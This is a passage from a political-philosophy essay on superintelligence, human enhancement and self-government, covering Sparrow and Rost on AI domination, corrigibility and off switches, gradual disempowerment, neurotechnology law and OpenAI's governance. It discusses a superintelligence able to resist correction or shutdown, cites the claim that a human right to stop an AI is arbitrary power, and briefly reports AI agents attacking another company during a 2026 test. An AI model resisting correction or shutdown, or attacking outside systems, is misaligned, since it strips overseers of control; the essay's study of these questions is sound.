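His example of the aliens also doesn't show that a machine should decide how people run their own schools or hospitals, because there the machine is protecting others from mass murder. The comparison with parents is weaker still, since good parents prepare their children to manage without them. Scott Alexander feared that banning superintelligence would mean a permanent childhood for civilisation, but life under a guardian nobody can outgrow is also a permanent childhood.

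Luck is right, however, that freedom isn't the only good. Someone who wants to be free can still accept a master in order to survive a plague. If the first premise means only that freedom is valuable, the argument gives one strong reason against superintelligence, which other reasons might outweigh. Sparrow concludes little more than this, so he and Luck disagree mainly about how much freedom matters. Both agree that people would be less free, so Luck's reply gives no reason to think that people would still govern themselves.

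### Could the machine be unable to interfere?

Sparrow grants that people would remain free if the machine could not act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it incapable of wanting to. But he doubts that a being with such limits would count as an agent, or that engineers could impose them on a superintelligence. He also thinks a machine with a fixed idea of people's interests would go wrong when those interests changed.

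The first doubt is weak. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. The third is more serious, because people would need some way to correct the machine. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to change it or switch it off. Rost lists the ways in which a superintelligence might be corrigible:

- It values being corrected, in which case somebody must first have solved the problem of giving it the right values.
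- Its design makes resistance impossible however clever it becomes, which nobody has shown how to do.
- It isn't capable enough to resist, in which case it is not the machine people were worried about.
- It works out for itself that accepting correction is wise.

On the first and last of these, people can switch the machine off only because it lets them. By Pettit's standard it still dominates them, like a king who promises to abdicate whenever his subjects ask. Yet democracies already depend on this kind of restraint. Many armies could overthrow their governments but don't, partly because soldiers believe it would be wrong. But a single machine needs nobody's cooperation, whereas a coup needs that of thousands of people, any of whom may refuse.

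An off switch that the machine could not override would meet much of Sparrow's objection, provided that people could use it without disastrous results. If the machine ran the hospitals and the power grid, switching it off might kill thousands of people, so a vote on whether to keep it running would offer no real choice. Someone must also hold the switch, and a government or company that held it could become the citizens' master in place of the machine unless they could control that holder.

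This kind of control might be unfair to the machine. *The Veto Variable* notes that a human right to stop an AI at any time, for any reason, is itself arbitrary power. If the machine could have a claim to freedom, Pettit's principle would count against its owners too.

Rost asks whether a constitution could solve these problems. He imagines a superintelligence with a narrow task, such as verifying treaties, while elected governments keep all other powers, can override the machine and must regularly renew its mandate. Even assuming that the machine at least tries to do its job, he finds that the arrangement fails four of his six tests. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, the tendency of the machine's task to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, that citizens could not assess the machine's reasons or effectively contest its power, need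 new political theory.

Rost's most original point is that a large enough gap in intelligence would make checks on an institution liable to fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace her. Suppose there are three such checks and each fails one time in five. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases. If they all depend on the same ability to understand the institution, all three can fail in 20% of cases.

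Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of superintelligent systems, considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That is reasonable, but he assumes that a superintelligence would use reasoning that people can't follow. One that could explain most of its decisions would do better on his tests, though people would still need the power to reject them.

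### States, firms and rival machines

Sparrow's argument largely condemns powerful states and companies too, since they can also interfere in people's lives. Republicans readily accept this. Constitutions and trade unions exist partly to stop governments and employers from having arbitrary power. Sparrow suggests that some writers on friendly AI avoid the subject of domination because powerful technology companies and their founders fund their work.

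A harder objection is that any large enough group of citizens could band together and enslave the rest. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that if the possibility of interference destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. Republican theorists can answer that such a group would first have to form, and others could resist while it did, whereas a superintelligence could act at once. But this answer makes domination a matter of degree, as Pettit says it is, so Sparrow has to compare life under the machine with the lives people have now.

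Some people would be better off under the superintelligence. A woman with a violent husband and a corrupt local police force already has several masters. A superintelligence that protected her from all of them would leave her with one master that treated her well. She might reasonably prefer that, and she would probably be freer in her daily life. An accountable government could give her the same protection without becoming her master, but she may not live under one. Sparrow's argument is therefore weaker for people who live under tyrants than for people in working democracies.

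Several competing superintelligences might be safer than one. Rost thinks systems with different goals could check each other, and that any acceptable arrangement would probably need such systems. Competition would help if people could switch systems or use one to challenge the rest. But ordinary people might end up like a small country between great powers, safe only as long as the powers are evenly matched. If the systems had similar training, they might make the same mistakes. If they could reach agreements with each other, people would need some way to take part in those agreements.

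### Losing influence without a seizure of power

All of this assumes a ruler that people can identify. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their societies without any machine trying to take it. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income. If AI systems did the work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want.

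States need their citizens to pay taxes and to staff the army and the courts. Soldiers can also refuse orders. The 1991 coup in Moscow, whose defeat Kurzweil credited largely to fax machines, failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. Automated forces might not refuse such an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labor with countries that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens.

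*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which show that a state can look after its citizens fairly well while giving them little say. Similarly, the proposed tax could support people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make the government depend on AI for its income.

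In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve, and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In the more extreme outcome, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a speculative scenario in which something like the milder outcome develops over about thirty years.

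Political power doesn't always follow economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to create them. But neither case shows what happens when a government can do without nearly everyone, which no country has yet experienced. Pensioners live among people whose work the state needs, and most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay tax.

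Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for Sparrow's account of what people would lose, because domination requires a dominator and there might not be one. Thousands of separate systems would each do a limited job, and no single one could overrule the public. People might still be unable to change the laws they live under, in which case they would have lost their share in making those laws without being dominated by anyone.

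People might also agree to every step that ends their self-government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset its goals, and argues that many sensible decisions to delegate can add up to losing that ability. Rost expects elected legislatures to hand over one task after another because the machine did the last one so well. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, adds that people may stop questioning a system they regard as infallible, just as people don't check a calculator. If Innerarity is right that people work out what they want through politics, they would be giving up that process too.

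Delegating decisions to an AI need not end self-government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back. It argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to recover it. A city that lets an AI system plan its bus routes still governs its buses if the council can reject the plan and somebody else can write another. But if the city has employed no planners for twenty years, the council may still have the legal right to take over but nobody who knows how to plan the routes.

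## Would merging change who counts as an equal citizen?

Danaher discussed enhancing citizens so that they could follow the algorithms that govern them. If such enhancement worked, some people would refuse it and others could not afford it, so the citizens of one country might differ in ability far more than they do now. Democracies give adults one vote each despite large differences in knowledge and intelligence. Several philosophers doubt that this equality would survive if those differences grew much larger.

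### Fukuyama and the line around the human being

When the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. His essay *Transhumanism* (2004) argued that its first victim might be equality. The American Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, but in 1776 this left out women and black people, and Americans fought their most serious political battles over who counted as fully human. Rich societies slowly came to accept that being human is enough to count as an equal. Fukuyama thinks this agreement rests on a belief that everyone shares an essence that matters more than skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. He asks what rights people will claim if they make themselves superior, and what rights the people left behind will still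 have.

Bostrom (2004) replied, in an essay also called *Transhumanism*, that Fukuyama's argument assumes that there is a human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He set aside his doubts about the first assumption and attacked the other two. We would not deny moral status to a visitor from outer space who had consciousness and moral agency like ours just because she wasn't human. Fukuyama could answer that the human essence is the capacity for moral agency, but a longer life and a better memory don't remove that capacity.

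The philosopher Allen Buchanan reached a similar conclusion in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He thinks that people have equal status because they can reason about what to do and hold one another to account, and that enhanced people would have the same status as everyone else. In a later book, which Jotterand (2011) reviewed, he urged people to ask how to use the technology responsibly instead of arguing about whether to change human nature.

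Bostrom and Buchanan have the stronger philosophical argument, but Fukuyama's criterion has a practical advantage because nobody has to take a test to qualify. James Hughes, the social-democratic transhumanist, would base citizenship on personhood and calls people who insist on humanity "human-racists". According to IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, advocates of personhood regard fetuses and the brain-dead as lives without interests. Many readers will accept that, but newborn babies and people with severe dementia can't give reasons either. Bostrom suggested deciding the hardest cases separately, which leaves open who would decide them.

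Tests of capacity also have a bad political record. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting, until Congress suspended the tests there in 1965.

Bostrom expected enhanced and unenhanced people to be able to live together in one society. His paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argued that laws and institutions already help keep large groups of citizens from enslaving smaller ones, and it predicted a continuum of differently modified people rather than two species. This answers fears of slavery or war well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about citizenship, because people with equal status can still have very unequal influence. Someone who can't read has the same rights as her neighbours, but her society conducts most of its business in writing. If enhanced citizens drafted laws and contracts that only they could follow, everyone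 else could still vote, but their votes would be much less useful to them.

Bostrom wanted enhancement to be as widely available and affordable as possible. That would help people who couldn't pay for it, but not people who didn't want it.

Fukuyama may have lost interest in limiting technology. *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama*, in First Things, complains that his later work ignores the limits he once tried to set.

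### Habermas on being designed by someone else

Habermas had mostly kept philosophy out of questions about the good life, but he made an exception for genetic engineering in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001 in German). He worried that a person whose parents had chosen some of her genes might not be able to see herself as the sole author of her life. A child can argue with her upbringing and reject much of it as an adult, but she can't do the same with genes her parents chose. Habermas feared that this would "undermine the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings", since she could never do to her designers what they had done to her. He accepted genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

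Bostrom replied that a person whose parents chose her genes has no less say in them than if they had been left to chance. Good health and a wide range of talents would probably give her more choices. He also recalled that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned of their origin.

Habermas's objection concerns a designed child's relationship to other people, so pointing out that chance also shapes children doesn't fully answer it. Genes set by chance don't reflect anyone's plans for her. But parents who start a child on the violin at three also have plans for her, and the training may change her brain permanently. Bostrom asks whether anyone would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women if it made their children more musical. Habermas gives parents a good reason not to design a child for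 one particular life, but he doesn't show that a designed child would grow up to be less than an equal citizen.

An adult who chooses an implant is her own designer, so most of Habermas's argument does not apply to her. It does apply if parents choose implants for their children. It may also apply to mind uploading. If Schneider is right that uploading can end a person, the woman who consents to it is designing somebody else. A milder form of the argument applies to any device its maker can update, because the user has no comparable power over the maker.

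### Could enhanced people outrank everyone else?

Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right. Most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep, and a sheep a higher status than a rock. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Once a being can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable by them, further ability adds nothing to its status. On this view, no amount of enhancement would give anyone a higher moral status than an ordinary person.

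Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues that the threshold may hold only within the range of abilities people have now. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement matters, from a weak one, above which only a large improvement matters. A language school uses weak thresholds. Students whose Spanish differs somewhat can sit in the same intermediate class, but a student who is much better belongs in the advanced one. Either kind of threshold is compatible with the equality of all living persons, because nobody alive is far enough above the rest to show which is right.

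Buchanan found it hard to believe in a higher status when nobody could say what it would be based on. Agar answers that we should expect not to know its basis. If the status depended on a kind of reasoning beyond us, anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do it, and so would already have the status.

His positive argument is inductive. Rocks, sentient animals and persons have three different levels of status, and the range of possible minds above ours is vast, so it would be surprising if none of those minds had a fourth, higher level. He calls beings at that level post-persons and thinks they would be right to believe they counted for more than persons.

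The philosopher Jeff McMahan had already suggested how post-persons might count for more. Most people think it can be right to sacrifice a few innocent people to save a great many, for example by sending workers into a failing nuclear reactor to save a town. If it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save a thousand, it might still be wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save fewer than a million.

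Agar thinks ordinary people would lose more than this. He assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserved, but says they might still be entitled to use us as we use rhesus monkeys. We run painful experiments on the monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and don't offer them the treatments. If post-persons did the same to us, we could justly complain only about whoever had created them. Agar concludes that people should avoid any cognitive enhancement radical enough to risk this. He doesn't claim to be certain, but argues that, as with climate change, a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is reason enough to act.

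The induction is the weakest part of Agar's argument. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because she can give reasons and answer for what she does. A fourth level of moral status would seem to need a capacity that is equally new, and much better reasoning isn't obviously a new capacity. Agar could reply that we may be unable to imagine the new capacity, just as a sheep can't imagine accountability. That makes a fourth level possible but does little to make it likely.

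He also thinks people should defer to cleverer beings about moral status, provided that those beings are sincere, as a student defers to a mathematician. But post-persons would be judging their own rank, while a mathematician has nothing to gain from 0.999… being equal to 1. Sincerity would not guarantee that post-persons were right, since many aristocrats sincerely believed in their own superior rank.

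Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) charges Agar with favouring ordinary persons. The charge is awkward for Agar because, if post-persons really count for more, their gains should also weigh heavily. Someone could even argue that enhancement lowers moral status, a view *Weak transhumanism* attributes to J. Gray. On that view, a being's claims on others depend on how vulnerable it is, and beings who could control their own mental states would be less vulnerable than we are.

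None of this settles who may vote or hold office. Estlund asks the expert "what makes you boss?", and the same question applies to someone with higher moral status. I worry more that enhanced people might wrongly claim that status and have the power to enforce the claim. Buchanan's threshold would give everyone else a good reason to reject the claim, but they would still need the power to resist it.

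### Kompridis on who decides what people become

Fukuyama, Habermas and Agar each try to identify what enhancement would damage. The philosopher Nikolas Kompridis is more concerned that the public has never had the discussion. In *Technology's Challenge to Democracy* (2009), he writes that the kind of future we want as a species "is being decided without consultation or consent".

Kompridis holds that biology doesn't determine what human beings should become, so scientists can't settle the question by learning more biology. Yet some researchers already assume an answer. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that science now sees living things as biochemical machines. Kompridis also accuses modern liberalism of reducing questions about the good life to matters of individual choice. Liberal politics helps the researchers' answer spread because it presents each new technology as one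 more option for free individuals, which makes it seem pointless to question where these technologies are leading as a whole.

Kompridis doesn't think regulation is enough. A rule that allows treatment and forbids enhancement needs a clear boundary between them, and there isn't one. Habermas noticed this problem too, but Kompridis thinks he tried to solve it too hastily, by reasserting old distinctions between what is born and what is made. Regulators also tend to act late. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years while it caused tens of thousands of heart attacks.

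For a real public debate, citizens would need official and unofficial places to speak and be heard. Kompridis expects them to become well informed by taking part, not beforehand. They would also need a way of talking about technology that doesn't automatically make a critic of progress sound like an enemy of science. He doesn't expect them to agree on what a human being is. The purpose of the debate would be to work out what it means to live by one conception of the human being or another, and to stop any of them from becoming the only one.

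Bostrom replies to this sort of argument that people should consult their own consciences. He cites the compulsory eugenics programmes of the last century as a warning about governments that decide what kinds of people there should be. That is a strong objection to an official definition of the human, but Kompridis doesn't want one either. Private choices can also combine to produce a result nobody chose. A man who never wanted a car, for example, still lives in a city built for cars. Fukuyama similarly asked whether anyone could hold back if some people moved ahead.

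Kompridis has less to say about how the debate should end. A hospital that has to approve or refuse an implant next week needs an answer, and agreeing to keep the question open doesn't provide one. He also too readily believed the futurists he opposed, repeating a warning that self-copying robots could consume the planet within weeks and calling it "not improbable". Seventeen years later, implants are at the stage of moving cursors and decoding attempted speech, so the public still has time to decide, at least about merging.

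### When a company runs part of someone's mind

Dependence is a more immediate threat to equal citizenship. Someone who thinks with the help of a company's device depends on the company not to watch her, steer her or cut her off. Pettit would count this dependence as domination unless the user has some way to control the company.

*Transhumanism as Capitalist Continuity* (Lockhart, 2025) describes the enhanced human as "a subscription model wrapped in flesh" and asks whether people will be Apple, Meta or Google humans. The article is theoretical and offers little evidence that this is happening. But companies have already abandoned people with implants. Second Sight, an American firm, stopped supporting its retinal implant around 2019, when more than 350 people had one, and left them with no reliable source of repairs. In Australia, Rita Leggett had an experimental implant that warned her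 of epileptic seizures, and she felt that she and the device had become one. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes.

People who think this is nothing new can point out that pacemakers and insulin pumps also depend on their makers. Phones record where their owners go and what they read, and a search history probably reveals far more about someone's politics than any headset on sale. If Clark is right that people already think with their tools, companies have had access to our minds for years. The remedy would then be better privacy and competition law for everyone, and special rules for brain devices might distract lawmakers from phones.

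A person can leave her phone at home, but she needs a surgeon to remove an implant. A phone records only what she types, says or does near it. In 2025, Stanford researchers reported decoding sentences that people with implants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The implants sometimes picked up words nobody had asked the participants to imagine, such as numbers they were counting silently, so the team tested a password that the user had to think of before decoding would start.

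This matters for democracy because voters need some privacy to make up their minds. Most democracies have a secret ballot because an employer or landlord who can see how someone votes can punish them for it. Someone who could read a voter's unspoken words could learn her choice without seeing her ballot.

People can look at a newsfeed and notice when it is meant to make them angry, but they may not notice when a brain implant changes their mood. Doctors have reported mania and compulsive gambling in some Parkinson's patients after deep brain stimulation, and families have sometimes noticed the change before the patient did. Nobody intended those effects, and nobody can yet use a stimulator to give someone a political opinion. But a company that could adjust its users' moods would be influencing the judgment they would need to object.

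Of the three dangers, I think being cut off is an old one made worse. Being watched becomes a new kind of danger only once devices can read unspoken words outside the laboratory. Being steered is the most clearly new, and it is also what companies are furthest from being able to do.

### What the law protects so far

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment says that technology must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law must protect brain activity and the information it yields.

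Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset reads electrical signals through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. He sued. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. The court also held that a company needs specific consent to use such data for research, even if the data are anonymous.

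The case is a small example of self-government working, because an elected parliament made a rule and a citizen used it against a foreign company. But Girardi was unusually well prepared, so his success is little evidence that an ordinary customer would win.

In the United States, the states moved first. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's change due to take effect in July 2026. The details make a large difference:

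- Colorado requires consent, but its definition covers neural data only if a company uses them, or means to use them, to identify someone.
- California lets people limit how companies use their neural data. It excludes anything a company infers from other sources, so a firm that works out a user's mood from her typing falls outside the definition.
- Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, which seems to leave out wristbands that read nerve signals on their way to the hand.

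In September 2025 three US senators proposed the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study what national rules should look like. That November the member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which UNESCO can't enforce. It advises against non-medical use of the technology on children and against employers using it to monitor workers' productivity, and it recommends stricter rules on products designed to influence behaviour.

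The state laws mainly cover monitoring people's brains and do little to regulate influencing them. Because they are privacy laws, they also don't set out what a company owes a patient when it stops supporting her implant. Someone in Leggett's position would need a law requiring companies to set aside money for repairs or publish the information another firm would need to take over support.

### Do democracies need better citizens?

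Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reverse the usual worry, fearing that democracy will fail if people remain as they are. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that human moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only those nearby. Now a few people with a modified virus could kill millions, and it is much easier to do great harm than to do equal good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu want research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, to be used alongside education.

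They applied this to democracy in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), arguing that voters in rich countries care most about themselves, their families and the next few years, so politicians who ask for large sacrifices for strangers or future generations tend to lose. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, they noted that proposals for dealing with climate change and global poverty had been available for decades, and blamed the failure to adopt them on a lack of moral motivation. Buchanan and Russell Powell had argued that good institutions can solve such problems without altering anyone.

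Both sides have some evidence. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without anyone first undergoing biomedical moral enhancement. But substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, and Persson and Savulescu could say that climate change is a harder test. They have no treatment to offer, however. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their admission that biomedical treatment of moral dispositions is possible in practice "only to a very small extent".

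John Harris, a philosopher who supports most kinds of enhancement, objects to this one because he thinks it threatens freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". For Harris, freedom lies in being able to know what is good and still not do it. He writes that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", so people who had to do what they knew was good would lose virtue as well as freedom.

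He also doubts that a drug could act on the right target. He argues that racism depends largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. A drug that weakened hostile feelings might also weaken the anger that decent people feel towards torturers.

Persson and Savulescu answer the objection about freedom with a dilemma. If people can be free even though their decisions are fully determined, a treatment only changes which decisions they make, and the treated person is as free as someone who is naturally kind and could never bring herself to torture anyone. If freedom requires decisions that nothing fully determines, then no treatment can fully determine them.

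This counters the claim that good people are unfree, but it doesn't address who would administer the treatment. Harris quotes Persson and Savulescu as saying that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory", and somebody would have to decide what counted as moral. Elections let citizens judge their government, and a government that could adjust its citizens' sense of justice would be shaping how they judged it, even if it meant well.

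Persson and Savulescu's most extreme example is the God Machine, an imagined computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks those that would lead to atrocities, without changing anyone's motives in advance. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say it would leave people with extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the freedom lost. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that denies people the possibility of choosing to be good should be called moral enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the related point that if an intervention restricts only what people can do, someone could keep all his immoral motives and merely be unable to act on them. Police and locked doors also restrict action, but citizens can repeal a law or dismiss a police chief, and the example leaves unclear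 how they would overrule the machine.

The case for compulsion also depends on which danger Persson and Savulescu have in mind. Preventing a terrorist from releasing a virus would require treating nearly everyone, because anyone who refused might be the one to release it, and the people most likely to release it are the least likely to volunteer. By contrast, a democracy needs only enough votes to pass climate policy. If a safe treatment existed and enough people chose to take it, the rest could decline, and Harris's objection would be much weaker.

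## Who is making these decisions now?

Compulsory moral enhancement and rule by superintelligence are still hypothetical. Several critics think the public is already losing control, to company executives rather than to machines. If they are right, their objection holds whether or not a singularity ever comes.

### Davis on the last word

Davis argues that the singularity story helps establish the business corporation as the final authority over social life. He takes his idea of sovereignty partly from the jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined it as "the monopoly over the last decision". By this definition, a company is sovereign if nobody can overrule it on the matters that shape how people live.

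Davis starts with the law, under which states create corporations and give them many of a citizen's rights without a citizen's duties. A corporation can also outlive everyone who works for it, and he thinks executives who hope to avoid death want the same permanence for their wealth and power. Their companies already run the phones, search engines and platforms that people need for ordinary life. Davis expects general AI to deepen this dependence and earn the companies enough money to escape the states that created them, leaving a system that is "libertarian for the oligarchs, authoritarian for the rest of us".

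He calls this outcome possible but not probable, and his evidence for the escape is thin. He mentions plans for private islands and city-states, and Google barges that he says could have stayed in international waters for a couple of years. Google had talked about using the barges as showrooms, and reportedly gave them up after the US Coast Guard raised fire safety concerns that a sovereign could have ignored.

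The argument about immortality is weak too. Some technology executives want to live forever, but a company run by people resigned to dying would have just as much reason to build a product that everyone depends on.

Davis's point about dependence is stronger, and it doesn't require any theory of what executives want. A government may have the legal right to overrule a company but be afraid to use it if its army and hospitals run on the company's systems. AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business* describes how technology companies present themselves as "too strategically important to fail". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that such talk is a cover for concentrating more power and funding. To test Davis's thesis, we need to know who can legally overrule the companies and whether they would be willing to do so.

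### Gebru and Torres on a shared ideology

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's research on AI ethics, and Émile Torres blame companies' pursuit of general AI on a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that people will soon create superhuman intelligence), cosmism (which looks to space and posthuman minds), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

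According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres give several reasons for treating these beliefs as one movement. The beliefs share roots in transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. They also share a hope of paradise and a fear of apocalypse, and many people hold several of them. Gebru and Torres also find the old prejudices in the movement today, including a preoccupation with IQ, and they point to the billions of dollars it has received from wealthy supporters.

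Gebru and Torres's argument about safety does not depend on this history. They say that engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for, and that a system meant to do everything has no specific purpose. They therefore want researchers to build tools with defined uses. They also accuse companies of presenting themselves as guardians against extinction while releasing unsafe products. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

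In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Brennan accepts that the two share some unusual assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread through space, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. The label can help an outsider follow the conversation, but it is a poor guide to who threatens self-government, because Yudkowsky wants governments to control AI by treaty and Andreessen wants them not to interfere.

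James Hughes and Eli Sennesh make a similar complaint from the left, arguing that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. Hughes's own social-democratic transhumanism is a good example of such a wing. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), he and Sennesh discussed an alternative to "bourgeois futurism".

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, accuses Torres of judging ideas by their origins. Someone could attack democracy the same way, by inventing a category called "Demotism" that also includes fascism and communism, and then listing the people Demotists have killed. This is a fair objection to the genealogy. Julian Huxley was a eugenicist, but that doesn't make it wrong to want a longer life. The objection doesn't refute the claim about present attitudes, however, which would be damaging if true, whatever its history.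 To establish that claim, Gebru and Torres would need evidence about the movement as a whole, which quotations from its leading figures can't provide.

Their account of the companies' history is stronger. *TESCREAL*, a later summary by Torres, repeats the claim that the race to build general AI grew out of this movement. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is strong evidence that the idea of superintelligence helped to create these companies. Yudkowsky now wants to stop them, which suggests that he had little control over what they did with the idea.

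In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, which supports Gebru and Torres's warning about systems that nobody can test properly. But people worried about superintelligence had also predicted that an AI system would escape its developer's control, and their warnings are now harder to dismiss as a distraction.

### The board that the world would elect

In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" His answer was that OpenAI was working out how people in "wide swaths of the world" could vote for members of a new governance board.

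The election never happened. The New Atlantis describes a later version of the idea, in which representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions would write a document saying what AI systems should and should not do, and developers would follow it. The public would have no vote in this version, and some of those governments would not have been elected. Altman didn't explain what would happen to a developer who ignored the document.

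The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that investors had no seats on OpenAI's board and that the company's charter required the directors to serve the interests of "humanity". On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, hundreds of employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft hired Altman and demanded changes to OpenAI's governance, and within days he was back as chief executive with a different board.

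The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out when the employees and Microsoft, which had invested billions, opposed them. Many employees owned shares in the company, which investors were reportedly about to value at around $80 billion. The directors barely explained their decision, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it was right. The episode therefore doesn't show that humanity's representatives lost to profit, but it does show that a mandate from humanity gives directors little power when humanity has no way to support them.

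In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety committee with Altman as a member. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Marcus compared the announcement with the 2016 promise and asked, "What happened to the wide swaths of the world?" Altman left the committee that September.

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025. A non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds and sells the AI. At the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

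OpenAI agreed to several of these conditions because it needed the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the restructuring. It had earlier wanted the non-profit to give up control, but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with them. This complicates Davis's argument, since two elected officials made one of the most valuable companies in the world change its plans. But they answer only to the voters of their own states, and the foundation's directors choose their own successors, so someone in Nairobi or Warsaw who uses ChatGPT every day has no vote on any of this.

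### What governments can enforce

Governments have passed some rules of their own. The table shows who made each rule, who can enforce it, and the largest fine.

| Measure | Who decided | Who can enforce it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Parliament and national governments | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
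| California SB 53 | State legislature and governor | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature and governor | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | President and six companies | Nobody | None |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe, or about 11 days' revenue, and about 26 minutes' revenue in California.

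The European Commission has the strongest powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from them, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This gives the Commission the final legal say within Europe. The powers are so new that nobody knows whether it would use them against a model that European businesses depend on.

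Worry about very powerful AI helped bring about the EU AI Act's special rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had none. Legislators added them after such models had spread, with stricter duties for developers of the most powerful ones. Under the accompanying code of practice, those developers should assess the risk of losing control of their models.

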